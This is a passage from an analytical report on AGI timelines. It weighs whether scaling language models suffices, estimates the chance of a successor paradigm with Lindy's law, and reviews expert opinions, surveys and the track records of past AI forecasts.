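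The opposite results would count against the view that language models are enough for AGI, but only after a fair attempt. That might mean that by 2029 developers had used ten times as much computing power and had trained their models specifically for open-ended work. If METR then repeated its November test and the models still couldn't design a useful evaluation, it would be hard to blame a lack of scale or effort. It would also count against this view if models began each new test of adaptation, like ARC-AGI-3, with scores near zero, because they would still be acquiring abilities one test at a time.

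If lasting memory or better judgement came from a successor approach, the sceptics would be right that scaling language models was not enough, even if AGI arrived as early as Demski expected.

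## How soon a different approach could reach AGI

If scaling language models isn't enough, AGI by the early 2030s requires researchers to find a better approach and developers to turn it into a working system. The chance of both by 2032 is probably around 5–15%. That range rests on several guesses, the least certain being how long a new method takes to mature.

### An estimate from Lindy's law

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that the chance of a different approach reaching AGI soon is fairly high. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for cases where we know only how long something has lasted so far. Its median prediction is that the thing will last that long again.

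Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates the rule with a geyser. Suppose you know nothing about geysers, and a sign says that this one last erupted ten minutes ago. It is quite likely to erupt within the next hour. If the sign says 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the hour is extremely unlikely, because it would mean you had arrived in the last hour of a 100,000-year cycle.

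The same reasoning gives a formula. Let L be the number of years between one major advance and the next, and a the number of years since the last one. If we are at a random point in the gap, the fraction that has already passed, a/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. We will wait at least t more years if L is at least a + t, which means that a/L is at most a/(a + t). So:

P(no successor after t more years) = a / (a + t)

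The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so a = 9 and the chance that a successor appears within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. That chance reaches 50% after nine years and 75% after 27. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, a = 16 and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years.

Alexander concludes that someone who thinks AGI needs an advance this large should still give a 25% chance that researchers will make it within three to five years. That is about when people who expect language models to lead to AGI think it will arrive. He thinks the wait is probably shorter than Lindy's law implies. Discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones, but fields also attract more researchers, and he thinks these effects usually cancel out. In AI, however, the number of researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI may soon do some of the research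 itself.

But Alexander recommends Lindy's law only for "conditions of true ignorance", and says that understanding the process is better. We do know what many of the proposed successors are and roughly how well they work, and none of them looks close to AGI. That is a reason to go somewhat below 25%, unless the successor is something nobody is watching.

### Which advances count, and whether one is enough

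The answer also depends heavily on which past advance starts the clock. The table applies the formula to the main dates on Alexander's list.

| Last advance of the required size | Years since (a) | Chance of another within 3 years | Within 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 60% | 82% |
| Human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 43% | 69% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 50% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | 36% |
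| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 | 5% | 13% |

People disagree about what belongs on such a list. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on routes from AGI to superintelligence, counts world models and test-time search as paradigm shifts. (Test-time search has a model explore several possible answers before settling on one.) On that definition, the last shift was very recent and the next is probably close, but the next is also much less likely to supply whatever language models lack. A forecaster who uses the 60% from the top row can't also assume that the next advance will be as important as the transformer.

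The gaps between the advances on the list vary a lot. Modern deep learning came 43 years after networks with several layers, which date from 1967, and the transformer came seven years later. In 1976, nine years after the 1967 advance, the formula would have given a 25% chance of another within three years, but the next one took 34. This doesn't refute the formula, which would also have given a 21% chance (9/43) of waiting at least that long, but it shows that the wait can be much longer than the median of nine years.

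AGI might also need more than one advance. For example, lasting memory and good judgement about open-ended work might turn out to be separate problems. If advances arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, the natural extension of Lindy's law is that the chance of at least k of them within t years is:

(t / (a + t))^k

With a = 9, the chance of two advances is about 6% within three years and 25% within nine. A critic who thinks language models have several unrelated flaws should use these lower numbers, unless they have reason to expect a single discovery to fix them all.

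A new method may also need many smaller improvements after it is invented before it works well. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to accumulated incremental changes, and only a minority to breakthroughs like the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a much larger share to the transformer.

### From invention to a working system

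Alexander's 25% is the chance of an invention, not of AGI. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. He thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up and wouldn't have to do so again, because the data centres now exist. A laboratory willing to bet on a method invented in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

This is a good reason to expect the next ChatGPT to take less than five years, but ChatGPT wasn't AGI. Nine years after the transformer, language models still aren't AGI, although developers have spent far more on them than on any earlier method.

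Suppose there is a 25% chance of a successor by spring 2029, as Lindy's law implies. Suppose also, using numbers invented for illustration, that this successor has a 30% chance of being enough for AGI and that developers need three years to build it up. The chance of AGI by this route by spring 2032 is then 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%.

The 30% and the three years are guesses, so the next table varies them and keeps the 2032 deadline. A longer build-up leaves less time for the invention.

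| Build-up | Chance of an invention early enough | AGI by 2032 if 10% likely to suffice | If 30% likely | If 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 36% | 4% | 11% | 21% |
| 3 years | 25% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 5 years | 10% | 1% | 3% | 6% |

These figures leave out methods that researchers have already invented, and the right idea may already be in an obscure paper. If existing proposals have a 10% chance of reaching AGI by 2032, the 7.5% rises to about 17% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.075). Existing proposals could therefore matter more to a short-term forecast than ideas no one has had yet.

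### The dispute over "AGI by 2032"

Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%. Bouchard's definition is strict, requiring AGI to match people in reliability, originality, adaptability and the ability to learn from very few examples. Most of the post criticizes language models, and some of that criticism is out of date. Bouchard suggested an unfamiliar video game as a task that language models were sure to fail, but GPT-6 Astra has since done well on a test of that kind.

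Bouchard wrote that even if someone found the right alternative approach soon, it was extremely unlikely to go from conception to AGI within seven years.

Byrnes, who has doubted language models since at least 2023, disagreed with this part. He asked Bouchard to imagine it was 2018, when AI couldn't pass a science test for 13-year-olds, and to imagine hearing a prediction about a method that existed only in a paper or two. Within seven years, the method would be the subject of 40,000 papers, pass doctoral qualifying exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Almost anyone would have called that extremely unlikely, but it happened. Byrnes added that a new method could develop faster today, because researchers have much more computing power, better software and far more colleagues who know how to do large training runs.

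Bouchard replied that language models still weren't AGI after those seven years. In 2025, most people who expected them to become AGI soon thought it would take another two to seven years. If they were right, the fastest known example would take 9 to 14 years from first demonstration to AGI. This is a strong reply. The forecasts of November 2026 are closer to the lower figure, but even AGI at the end of 2027 would come more than nine years after the first GPT model.

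Another participant, titotal, doubted that today's tools would help as much as Byrnes thought, because engineers have tuned them to today's methods and a different method would have its own bottlenecks. Byrnes accepted that only some tools would carry over, but pointed out that people already use JAX, software for training neural networks, for calculations unrelated to deep learning.

Bouchard later gave the slower example of backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust a network's values, which dates from 1970, 41 years before deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition. But computers were far too slow for deep learning during most of that time, which isn't true now. Bouchard also said the claim about seven years was largely an intuition. Byrnes suggested starting from about even odds that a method takes seven years or less, and said he wouldn't have objected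 if Bouchard had written "less than 20%".

Both ends of this range are hard to defend. If there is a 25% chance of an invention by 2029 and a 30% chance that it suffices, the total probability falls below 0.1% only if developers have less than a 1.3% chance of finishing within the next three years. Nobody knows enough about an unknown method to be that sure. But a 50% chance of finishing that quickly seems too high, because the most successful method in the history of AI has already taken more than seven years.

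### Byrnes's case for a sudden advance

Byrnes (2025) has a more radical reason for thinking a new method could mature quickly. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack and researchers haven't yet discovered.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex, its wrinkled outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings and is repeated about 100 million times. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and computers with this same brain design, unmodified. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what people do. He infers that there is an important learning algorithm nobody has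 found yet.

He then makes three claims about what would happen once someone did:

- Training would be very cheap. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system with human abilities from scratch, using a thousandth of the computing power of the leading language model of 2022. That is less than GPT-3 took in 2020.
- Very little research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. He guesses between 0 and 30 person-years, and says that *AI 2027* assumes millions.
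- The whole change, from a method that looks irrelevant to AGI to superintelligence, would take at most about two years.

The second claim follows from how he thinks such a system would learn. Language models got good quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks imitation also limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with Go. Reaching human level would be hard, but the same process would then take the system further with little extra work. People could also improve on the brain by giving the system more neurons, running it faster or copying it.

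In a long reply under the post, a commenter disputes almost all of this. They expect weak versions of any new method to come first, and expect developers to combine them with language models, which would make progress more gradual. Developers could also make the new system rely more on imitating people than brains do. The commenter also argues that a simple core doesn't imply a short development time, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, which took many years of research. They point out that computers took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. Even with AlphaZero's method, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one probably takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. The commenter expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster of chips more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence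 on a gaming card.

The reply is more convincing about speed. Early versions of a technology are usually inefficient, and Byrnes gives no example of a complex technology that went from irrelevant to dominant with 30 person-years of work. His examples of simple ideas that people overlooked for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases, support his claim that an important idea may still be undiscovered, but not his claim that it would be quick to develop.

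Even if Byrnes is right about speed, his forecast doesn't imply that AGI is likely within a few years. He thinks the new method will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, which in mid-2025 meant 2030 to 2050. He didn't rule out superintelligence by 2030 but was sceptical that anyone would manage it in under five years. If we spread his probability evenly over that range of 5 to 25 years, only about 10% falls before mid-2032.

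If he is right that a method can look irrelevant two years before it produces superintelligence, the lack of a promising rival to language models in 2026 is only weak evidence that none will reach AGI by 2029. But if the reply is right, a rival that will get there by then should already be showing some results.

### Whether very short forecasts need language models to succeed

One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that the success of language models is the only reason anyone expects AGI very soon. Setting that success aside, the reader saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method in the next five or ten years. Neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's algorithm. If language models showed some intelligence and then stopped improving, it wouldn't follow that AGI needed only one more insight.

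The evidence for AGI by 2028 or 2029 comes almost entirely from the performance of language models and their use in AI research. A forecaster who discounted this evidence would have little reason to think AGI more likely in the next three years than in any other three-year period.

But it goes too far for the early 2030s. Another reader answered that computing power is a separate reason to think AGI could arrive in the next decade. A training run using roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the reader expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. If AGI becomes possible once researchers can afford many experiments of that size, the next decade is an unusually likely time for it. The reader put the chance of AGI within ten years at around 20% if progress with language models stalled, though the figure would depend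 on how it stalled.

Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, without considering how capable AI had become. The rough method above, with a three-year build-up and a 30% chance of sufficiency, gives 13% by spring 2036 (7/16 × 0.30). The three estimates aren't independent and rely heavily on judgement, but they suggest that the probability of AGI without language models is well above zero and well below what most short-horizon forecasters give for AGI.

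If language models fail to reach AGI, it isn't obvious whether we should then expect a different approach to get there sooner or later than we had thought. The failure would show that a method can master examinations, programming and much of mathematics without producing general intelligence, which should make us expect AGI to be harder than it looked. But researchers would also know much more precisely what was missing.

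### The alternatives that companies are funding

Among alternative approaches, world models have the most support. Google DeepMind announced early in 2025 that it would build large models that simulate the world. LeCun left Meta the same year, and Transformer reports that his new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend world models beyond the physical world. Such a system might break a goal, such as entering a new market, into steps and test a plan internally before acting on it.

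Using V-JEPA 2, a model developed at Meta with LeCun's approach, a robot followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. Companies also use world models to generate realistic images and to train self-driving cars. But simulating actions in advance still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. According to Bouchard, when LeCun set out his approach in 2022, he guessed that human-level AI was at least 12 years away (2034 at the earliest), and probably much further.

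Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting on reinforcement learning from experience, whose best result is still AlphaZero. Bouchard notes that the pure form of this method failed at *StarCraft*, a strategy game in which players have far more possible actions at each moment than in the board games AlphaZero plays. Learning by trial and error can also take an enormous amount of practice. Transformer cites Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, while a teenager can pass a driving test after about 50 hours of practice.

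Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic. The rules are meant to make reasoning reliable, which it often isn't in neural networks alone. Marcus is the approach's best-known advocate and has argued with Alexander about it for years. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he answered "Probably so." Systems built only from rules did badly. In the 1970s, researchers wrote hundreds of rules for diagnosing bacterial infections, but had to leave out whatever doctors knew and couldn't put into words. The neurosymbolic approach seems to have less money behind it than some others, since most of the start-ups that Transformer describes are working on world models or reinforcement learning. It may also arrive without replacing language models. A language model that writes proofs for a program like Lean to check is already neurosymbolic in a loose sense.

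Large laboratories are exploring alternatives as well. Air Street Press' *The case for intelligence beyond language* describes a unit at Google DeepMind with about a thousand researchers and engineers and around a hundred projects. DeepMind has also released DiffusionGemma, which borrows a technique from image generation. It starts with noise and gradually turns it into a block of text, whereas most language models write one word fragment at a time. This would answer one of LeCun's complaints, but a model that still learns mainly from text is probably closer to an incremental change than to a successor. DeepMind's research suggests that Alexander went too far in writing that laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling works, although we don't know how much of its computing power DeepMind devotes to these projects.

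None of these approaches has yet matched the range of even the first version of ChatGPT, so the 10% chance for existing proposals in the earlier example seems high. With 5% instead, the total would be about 12%.

### What a stall would change

Genewein and colleagues think progress might keep accelerating, but that the current paradigm might equally reach its limits by the end of the decade. Alexander expects only a few months of confusion before progress resumes.

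If language models stopped improving, laboratories would want to work on different problems. One reader of Astral Codex Ten gave the example of continual learning. A company that replaces its model every few months has little commercial reason to build one that keeps learning after release, but it would have much more reason if new models were no longer better. The switch to reasoning models, which Demski cited in his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, is only partial evidence that laboratories could manage a larger change, because reasoning models could start from everything earlier models had learned. A brain-like system or a pure reinforcement learner might have to start from nothing, so progress might not resume where language models had stopped.

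The chips would be available too, but a new method would gain less from them than the usual figures suggest. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows each year by a factor of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from greater spending and 3 from better algorithms. A different method could use the extra hardware, which would provide about 53 times as much computing power after three years ((1.5 × 2.5)³). It might not be able to use the better algorithms, which account for another factor of 27, because researchers developed many of them for language models.

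Money is the main reason to doubt that the search would go smoothly. Investors who had paid for data centres expecting rapid progress might not pay for a second attempt with an unproven method. Bouchard adds that funding for unusual research is already scarce, and cites Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, who has said that even he struggles to get it. Astral Codex Ten gives airspeed as an example of a technology that stopped improving. The record rose through three or four generations of engines to about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and it still stands because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

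An example with invented numbers illustrates how these effects might balance. Suppose that after a stall there is a 50% chance that funding holds up and the search for a successor goes twice as fast, and a 50% chance that funding collapses and the search goes half as fast. Three years of searching would then equal six years at the original pace in the first case and a year and a half in the second. By Lindy's law, the chance of a successor would be 40% or 14%, and the average, 27%, is close to the original 25%. A stall might therefore change the average forecast very little but make the outcome much less certain.

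Which case is more likely depends on how language models stall. If they stopped improving but kept their customers, their developers would have the money and motive to look for something better. If customers also left, the search would depend much more on how expensive the successor was to develop. Researchers could still work on Byrnes's method, which he thinks needs only a few chips. A method that needed a large data centre would have to use an existing one, and at the five-year lifetime assumed earlier, chips bought in 2028 would have lost most of their value by 2033.

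## What experts believe and how well they have forecast

Every estimate of when AGI will arrive depends partly on judgement, so it makes sense to ask what informed people think. The premises of the argument from expert opinion are that informed people expect AGI soon and that their forecasts are reliable. Some very well-informed people do expect it soon, but many others don't, and surveys of experts give much later dates than laboratory leaders do. The second premise is even weaker, because nobody has a record of predicting AGI, and people who predicted other AI milestones well may be no better than anyone else at predicting this one.

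### Where nine well-known people stand

Someone's opinion of language models is often a poor guide to when they expect AGI. The table below places people only by what they have said about each subject. "Near" means by the end of 2033, about seven years away.

| | Language models enough, with incremental changes | Something more needed |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Amodei | Hassabis |
| Later | None of the nine | Sutskever; LeCun and Marcus (both borderline) |

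Altman, Karpathy, Chollet and Sutton are missing because each has left either the date or the method unclear.

Amodei gives the earliest date. According to Sarma and colleagues, he predicted in January 2026 that models would perform like Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. They treat him as a typical believer in scaling, but his forecast leaves room for new methods, because he expects AI that is good at coding and research to produce the next generation of models.

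Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that Hassabis, who stopped running Google DeepMind day to day in August to chair its board, now expects AGI within two to three years. In April he listed continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His place in the right-hand column is less certain than the date he gives, because the solutions to these problems might be incremental.

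Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that the "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025 and that AI has returned to an age of research, as Transformer reports. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review by Jessica Taylor, lists his forecast that AI would take 5 to 20 years to learn as well as a person, which from 2025 means 2030 to 2045.

LeCun's and Marcus's views on when AGI will arrive are harder to classify than their reputations suggest. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence”* (2026) reports that in September LeCun again called language models an unviable route to human-like intelligence, but the article gives no date for when such intelligence might arrive. In October 2024 he had said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, wrote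 that AGI won't arrive this decade. He sided with a forecast Hassabis had made in January, which Marcus takes to mean 2031 to 2036, and half of that range falls before the end of 2033.

Altman said in 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during the current American president's term, which ends in January 2029. In March 2026 he bet that researchers would find a new architecture as big an improvement as the transformer was over its predecessor. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as an admission that language models aren't enough. The words he quotes don't show this, because Altman could think that a better architecture exists, and that finding it would save a lot of money, without thinking that AGI requires it.

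Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2025 that AGI felt about a decade away and that the remaining problems were difficult but solvable. His timeline puts him in the later row, but the solutions could be either incremental changes or a successor approach.

Chollet and Sutton both doubt language models and give no date for AGI. Chollet said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (reprinted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). We can't get a date from this without knowing when he thought AGI would otherwise have arrived. If he had expected it in 2025, the delay would move it only to between 2030 and 2035. Sutton predicted that language models will stay at the leading edge of AI for no more than a decade. He could be right whether their successor reaches AGI in 2031 or never does.

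### Whether a view on method predicts a date

Sarma and colleagues link method and date much more tightly. Their "scaling maximalists" expect AGI by the early 2030s, and their "paradigm shift advocates" come in two kinds. The more optimistic ones think scaling will continue to help but that AGI needs some new architecture, and the table in the RAND review gives them dates from the mid-2030s to the 2040s. The more sceptical ones think deep learning has fundamental limits, and the table gives them the 2050s or later. (A further group, the "economic skeptics", may expect AGI soon but think it will change the economy slowly.)

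The grouping fits Amodei and Karpathy's date fairly well, but it is a poor fit for the people it should describe best. Hassabis sounds like an optimistic paradigm shift advocate, yet his date is 2028 or 2029. Sarma and colleagues put Marcus at the sceptical end, where the table implies a wait of at least 24 years, but he endorsed a forecast of 5 to 10 years. LeCun is their main example of a paradigm shift advocate, and the remark they quote from him allows for human-level AI by 2034 at the latest if his "decade" is right, though it also allows for a much longer wait.

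Sarma and colleagues allow for hybrid views, and they could classify Hassabis as a scaling maximalist by counting the ideas he thinks are missing as incremental. But we would then have to know when someone expects AGI before we could choose their group, so the grouping would be of little use for inferring that date from their opinion about method.

There does seem to be a weaker connection between doubting language models and expecting AGI later. The doubters mostly give dates in the 2030s or 2040s, later than Amodei's. But nine famous people aren't a representative sample, and some of the difference may come from their jobs, since Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all have leading roles at companies that sell language models.

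Hassabis's forecasts also show how quickly one person's date can change. In January he gave 5 to 10 years, in late spring about 2030, and in October two to three years. The midpoint of his range moved about four years earlier in nine months, from mid-2033 to spring 2029. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier dates. He has kept a demanding definition of AGI, which covers the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system could do most people's jobs without passing that test, so AGI in this report's sense might come before his date. However, Tom's Guide reports that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the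 public take AI more seriously, so some of his public remarks may not be careful forecasts.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys avoid the problem of relying on a few famous people, but they don't all ask about the same thing.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers about methods for reaching AGI, and Voss reports the result. AI Impacts asks researchers when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks about dates, but its panel includes economists and policy experts as well as people who build AI. The institute published its latest AGI forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

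| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, March 2025 | 475 AI researchers | Will scaling current AI approaches achieve AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | More than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading conferences | When will unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | Median 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Panel of experts, 339 at its launch | When will AI outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation? | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

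Critics of short-horizon forecasts often cite the AAAI figure, but it does not measure when respondents expected AGI. A respondent who expected a successor approach to reach AGI in 2029 would have given the same answer as one who thought AGI was impossible. The phrase "current AI approaches" could also mean either language models or deep learning in general, and the respondents answered before most of the progress in mathematics and adaptation.

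None of the three surveys appears to have reported dates separately for people who think scaling is enough and people who don't, and we can't work out how the views overlap by combining results from different surveys. Suppose a single survey had asked both questions, and that 76% of respondents doubted scaling while 50% expected AGI by 2042. Between 26% (76 + 50 − 100) and 50% would then hold both views. Even 26% would make it common to expect AGI within 16 years while doubting that scaling is enough, but we don't know whether the real respondents would answer this way.

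The forecast dates are unstable. AI Impacts' median for machines that can do every task was 2060 in its 2022 survey, 2047 a year later and 2042 in December 2024, a shift of 18 years in little more than two years. The median for "full automation of labor" fell from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Sarma and colleagues say that different ways of asking about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. That is about as large as the 13-year shift from 2060 to 2047, but the shift is still informative if AI Impacts asked the question the same way each time.

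The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble with question design. According to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report on the panel after a critic found that it had misdescribed a question. The question involved predicting what panellists would later judge to have happened, which is different from giving the probability that it will happen. If every panellist gives rapid progress a 30% chance, probably either most of them or hardly any will later say that progress was rapid, rather than 30% of them.

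The surveys therefore support a modest version of the first premise. AI researchers now expect machines to surpass people much sooner than they did in 2022, and many give early dates. But a typical respondent doesn't expect this within seven years. The surveys' stricter targets probably explain only part of the gap between their median dates and the laboratory leaders' dates.

### Forecasts that were too slow

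Recent results give some reason to trust the laboratory leaders over the surveys. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

Many of his examples come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

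| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Mostly well below Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Mostly 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Mostly 4% | Range included the result | 5.7% |
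| Annualized revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd scored his own forecasts and was fairly hard on himself. He says three of his five formal forecasts were within the range he gave and the other two were much too slow. But he counts some forecasts whose deadlines hadn't arrived, and five is a very small sample. If his ranges were meant to contain the right answer 80% of the time, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

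He blames his errors on two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected low benchmark scores to rise too slowly. While scores are low, the amount of progress that raises one from 2% to 4% will later raise it from 10% to about 20%, but he had expected it to reach only about 12%. These explanations are plausible, and he says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

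Experts' largest errors were about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked its respondents when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Checking it could take years, but if it is correct, the median was 28 years too late. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. On the institute's panel, a quarter of the experts gave the same milestone at least an 81% chance by 2040, and another quarter gave it no more than 30%.

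"Almost everyone" is too strong, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of predictions for benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were also about right for a test of research engineering and fairly close for two others. The only large miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. The median FrontierMath forecast was therefore higher than the 32% Todd predicted for a year later. The two surveys may have counted results differently, but these forecasters do not seem to have missed the trend.

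### Forecasts that were too early

Predictions of specific dramatic events have done much worse. Taylor checked public predictions about 2025 and found that most overestimated AI. For instance, Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of the year, and in March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, reaches a similar result, but from only five settled forecasts. The only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures include Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

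These collections and Todd's article seem to contradict each other because they select different kinds of forecast. Taylor points out that people who make memorable predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot to happen. The website deliberately picks the loudest predictions. The institute's panel must answer every question it receives, including the dull ones, so its record is better evidence about experts in general.

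Marking predictions true or false also hides how wrong they were. One person in Taylor's collection gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. That counts as a failure, but if OpenAI's proof holds up, the prediction was less than a year too early, while the AI researchers' median forecast was nearly three decades too late. The prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 also failed, but Anthropic later reported that Claude was writing 80% of the company's own code.

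Todd suggests multiplying the wait that company leaders predict by one to three, so a forecast of six months becomes 6 to 18. For AGI, this would turn Amodei's one to two years into one to six, and Hassabis's two to three into two to nine, or 2028 to 2035. This is a reasonable way to discount their optimism, but Todd derived the rule from much smaller milestones, and nobody has tested it on AGI.

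The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026) lists Musk's successive dates for AI that outperforms people. In 2024 he said the end of 2025, in January 2026 he said the end of that year or the next, and his latest date is the end of 2027 or 2028. The wording of the milestone varies, but it has stayed between one and two years away while two years have passed, so his forecasts give no information about when it will happen.

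Sceptics have a mixed record too. Marcus correctly predicted that no single AI system would complete more than 4 of 10 difficult tasks by the end of 2025. But he dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction in July 2025 by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that AI would soon rival the world's best mathematicians. Todd counts Schmidt among the few who foresaw what happened.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

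*AI 2027* is an unusually useful test of forecasting because it describes events month by month. Its forecasters graded it themselves and, according to Todd, found that events overall had moved 70–90% as fast as it predicted. Revenue, however, grew faster than forecast. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

If that pace continued, the superhuman coder would arrive between May and the end of 2027 instead of in March. Superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029, not in December 2027. (The story began in April 2025, so December 2027 is 32 months in, and 32 months of story would take 36 to 46 months.)

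But the pace so far is little evidence of whether the later events will happen at all. Up to now, the story has mostly depended on existing trends continuing and AI becoming more helpful to programmers. Its distinctive claim is that automated research then multiplies the speed of progress many times over, and that part is still in the future. Someone who expected the trends to continue until 2027 and then level off would have been just as accurate.

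### Why a good record isn't enough

AGI forecasters lack the feedback that makes weather forecasters reliable, because no AGI forecast has yet proved correct. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. It found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. The predictions also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, although the data were limited.

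Confident predictions about AI go back decades. In the late 1950s, the *New York Times* described a simple neural network, the perceptron, as the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The example shows that first-hand experience with a promising technology hasn't been enough to make people good at judging how far it will go. It doesn't refute today's forecasters, who have far better evidence.

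Success at predicting benchmarks and revenue is some evidence that forecasters understand AI progress, but it gives limited support to their AGI forecasts. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose we start with two equally likely theories, one on which benchmark progress stays fast and one on which it slows. We then see results that are four times as likely on the fast theory, so its probability rises from 50% to 80%. If AGI by 2032 has a 40% chance on the fast theory and a 5% chance on the slow one, our forecast for AGI rises from 22.5% to 33%. The new forecast depends mostly on the 40% figure, which no benchmark forecast has tested.

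The successful forecasts are also less independent than they look. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon all measure work that a computer can check, so a forecaster could have done well on all three just by realizing how much reinforcement learning would help with such work. Revenue is a more independent test, but it can grow quickly without AGI.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Much higher benchmark scores did not quickly transform the economy. The reason may only be that deployment takes time, but this is still a reason not to treat a benchmark as a measure of everything that matters.

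It also isn't clear whose expertise to prefer. AI researchers know the technology but usually have little practice at forecasting, while superforecasters have the reverse problem. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, and Sarma and colleagues report that the two groups still disagreed substantially about the dangers of AI after months of discussion. Since then, superforecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress more often than experts have, which is a reason to give their late dates for AGI less weight, but not a reason to adopt the earliest date anyone has proposed.

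### Broad forecasts and early preparation

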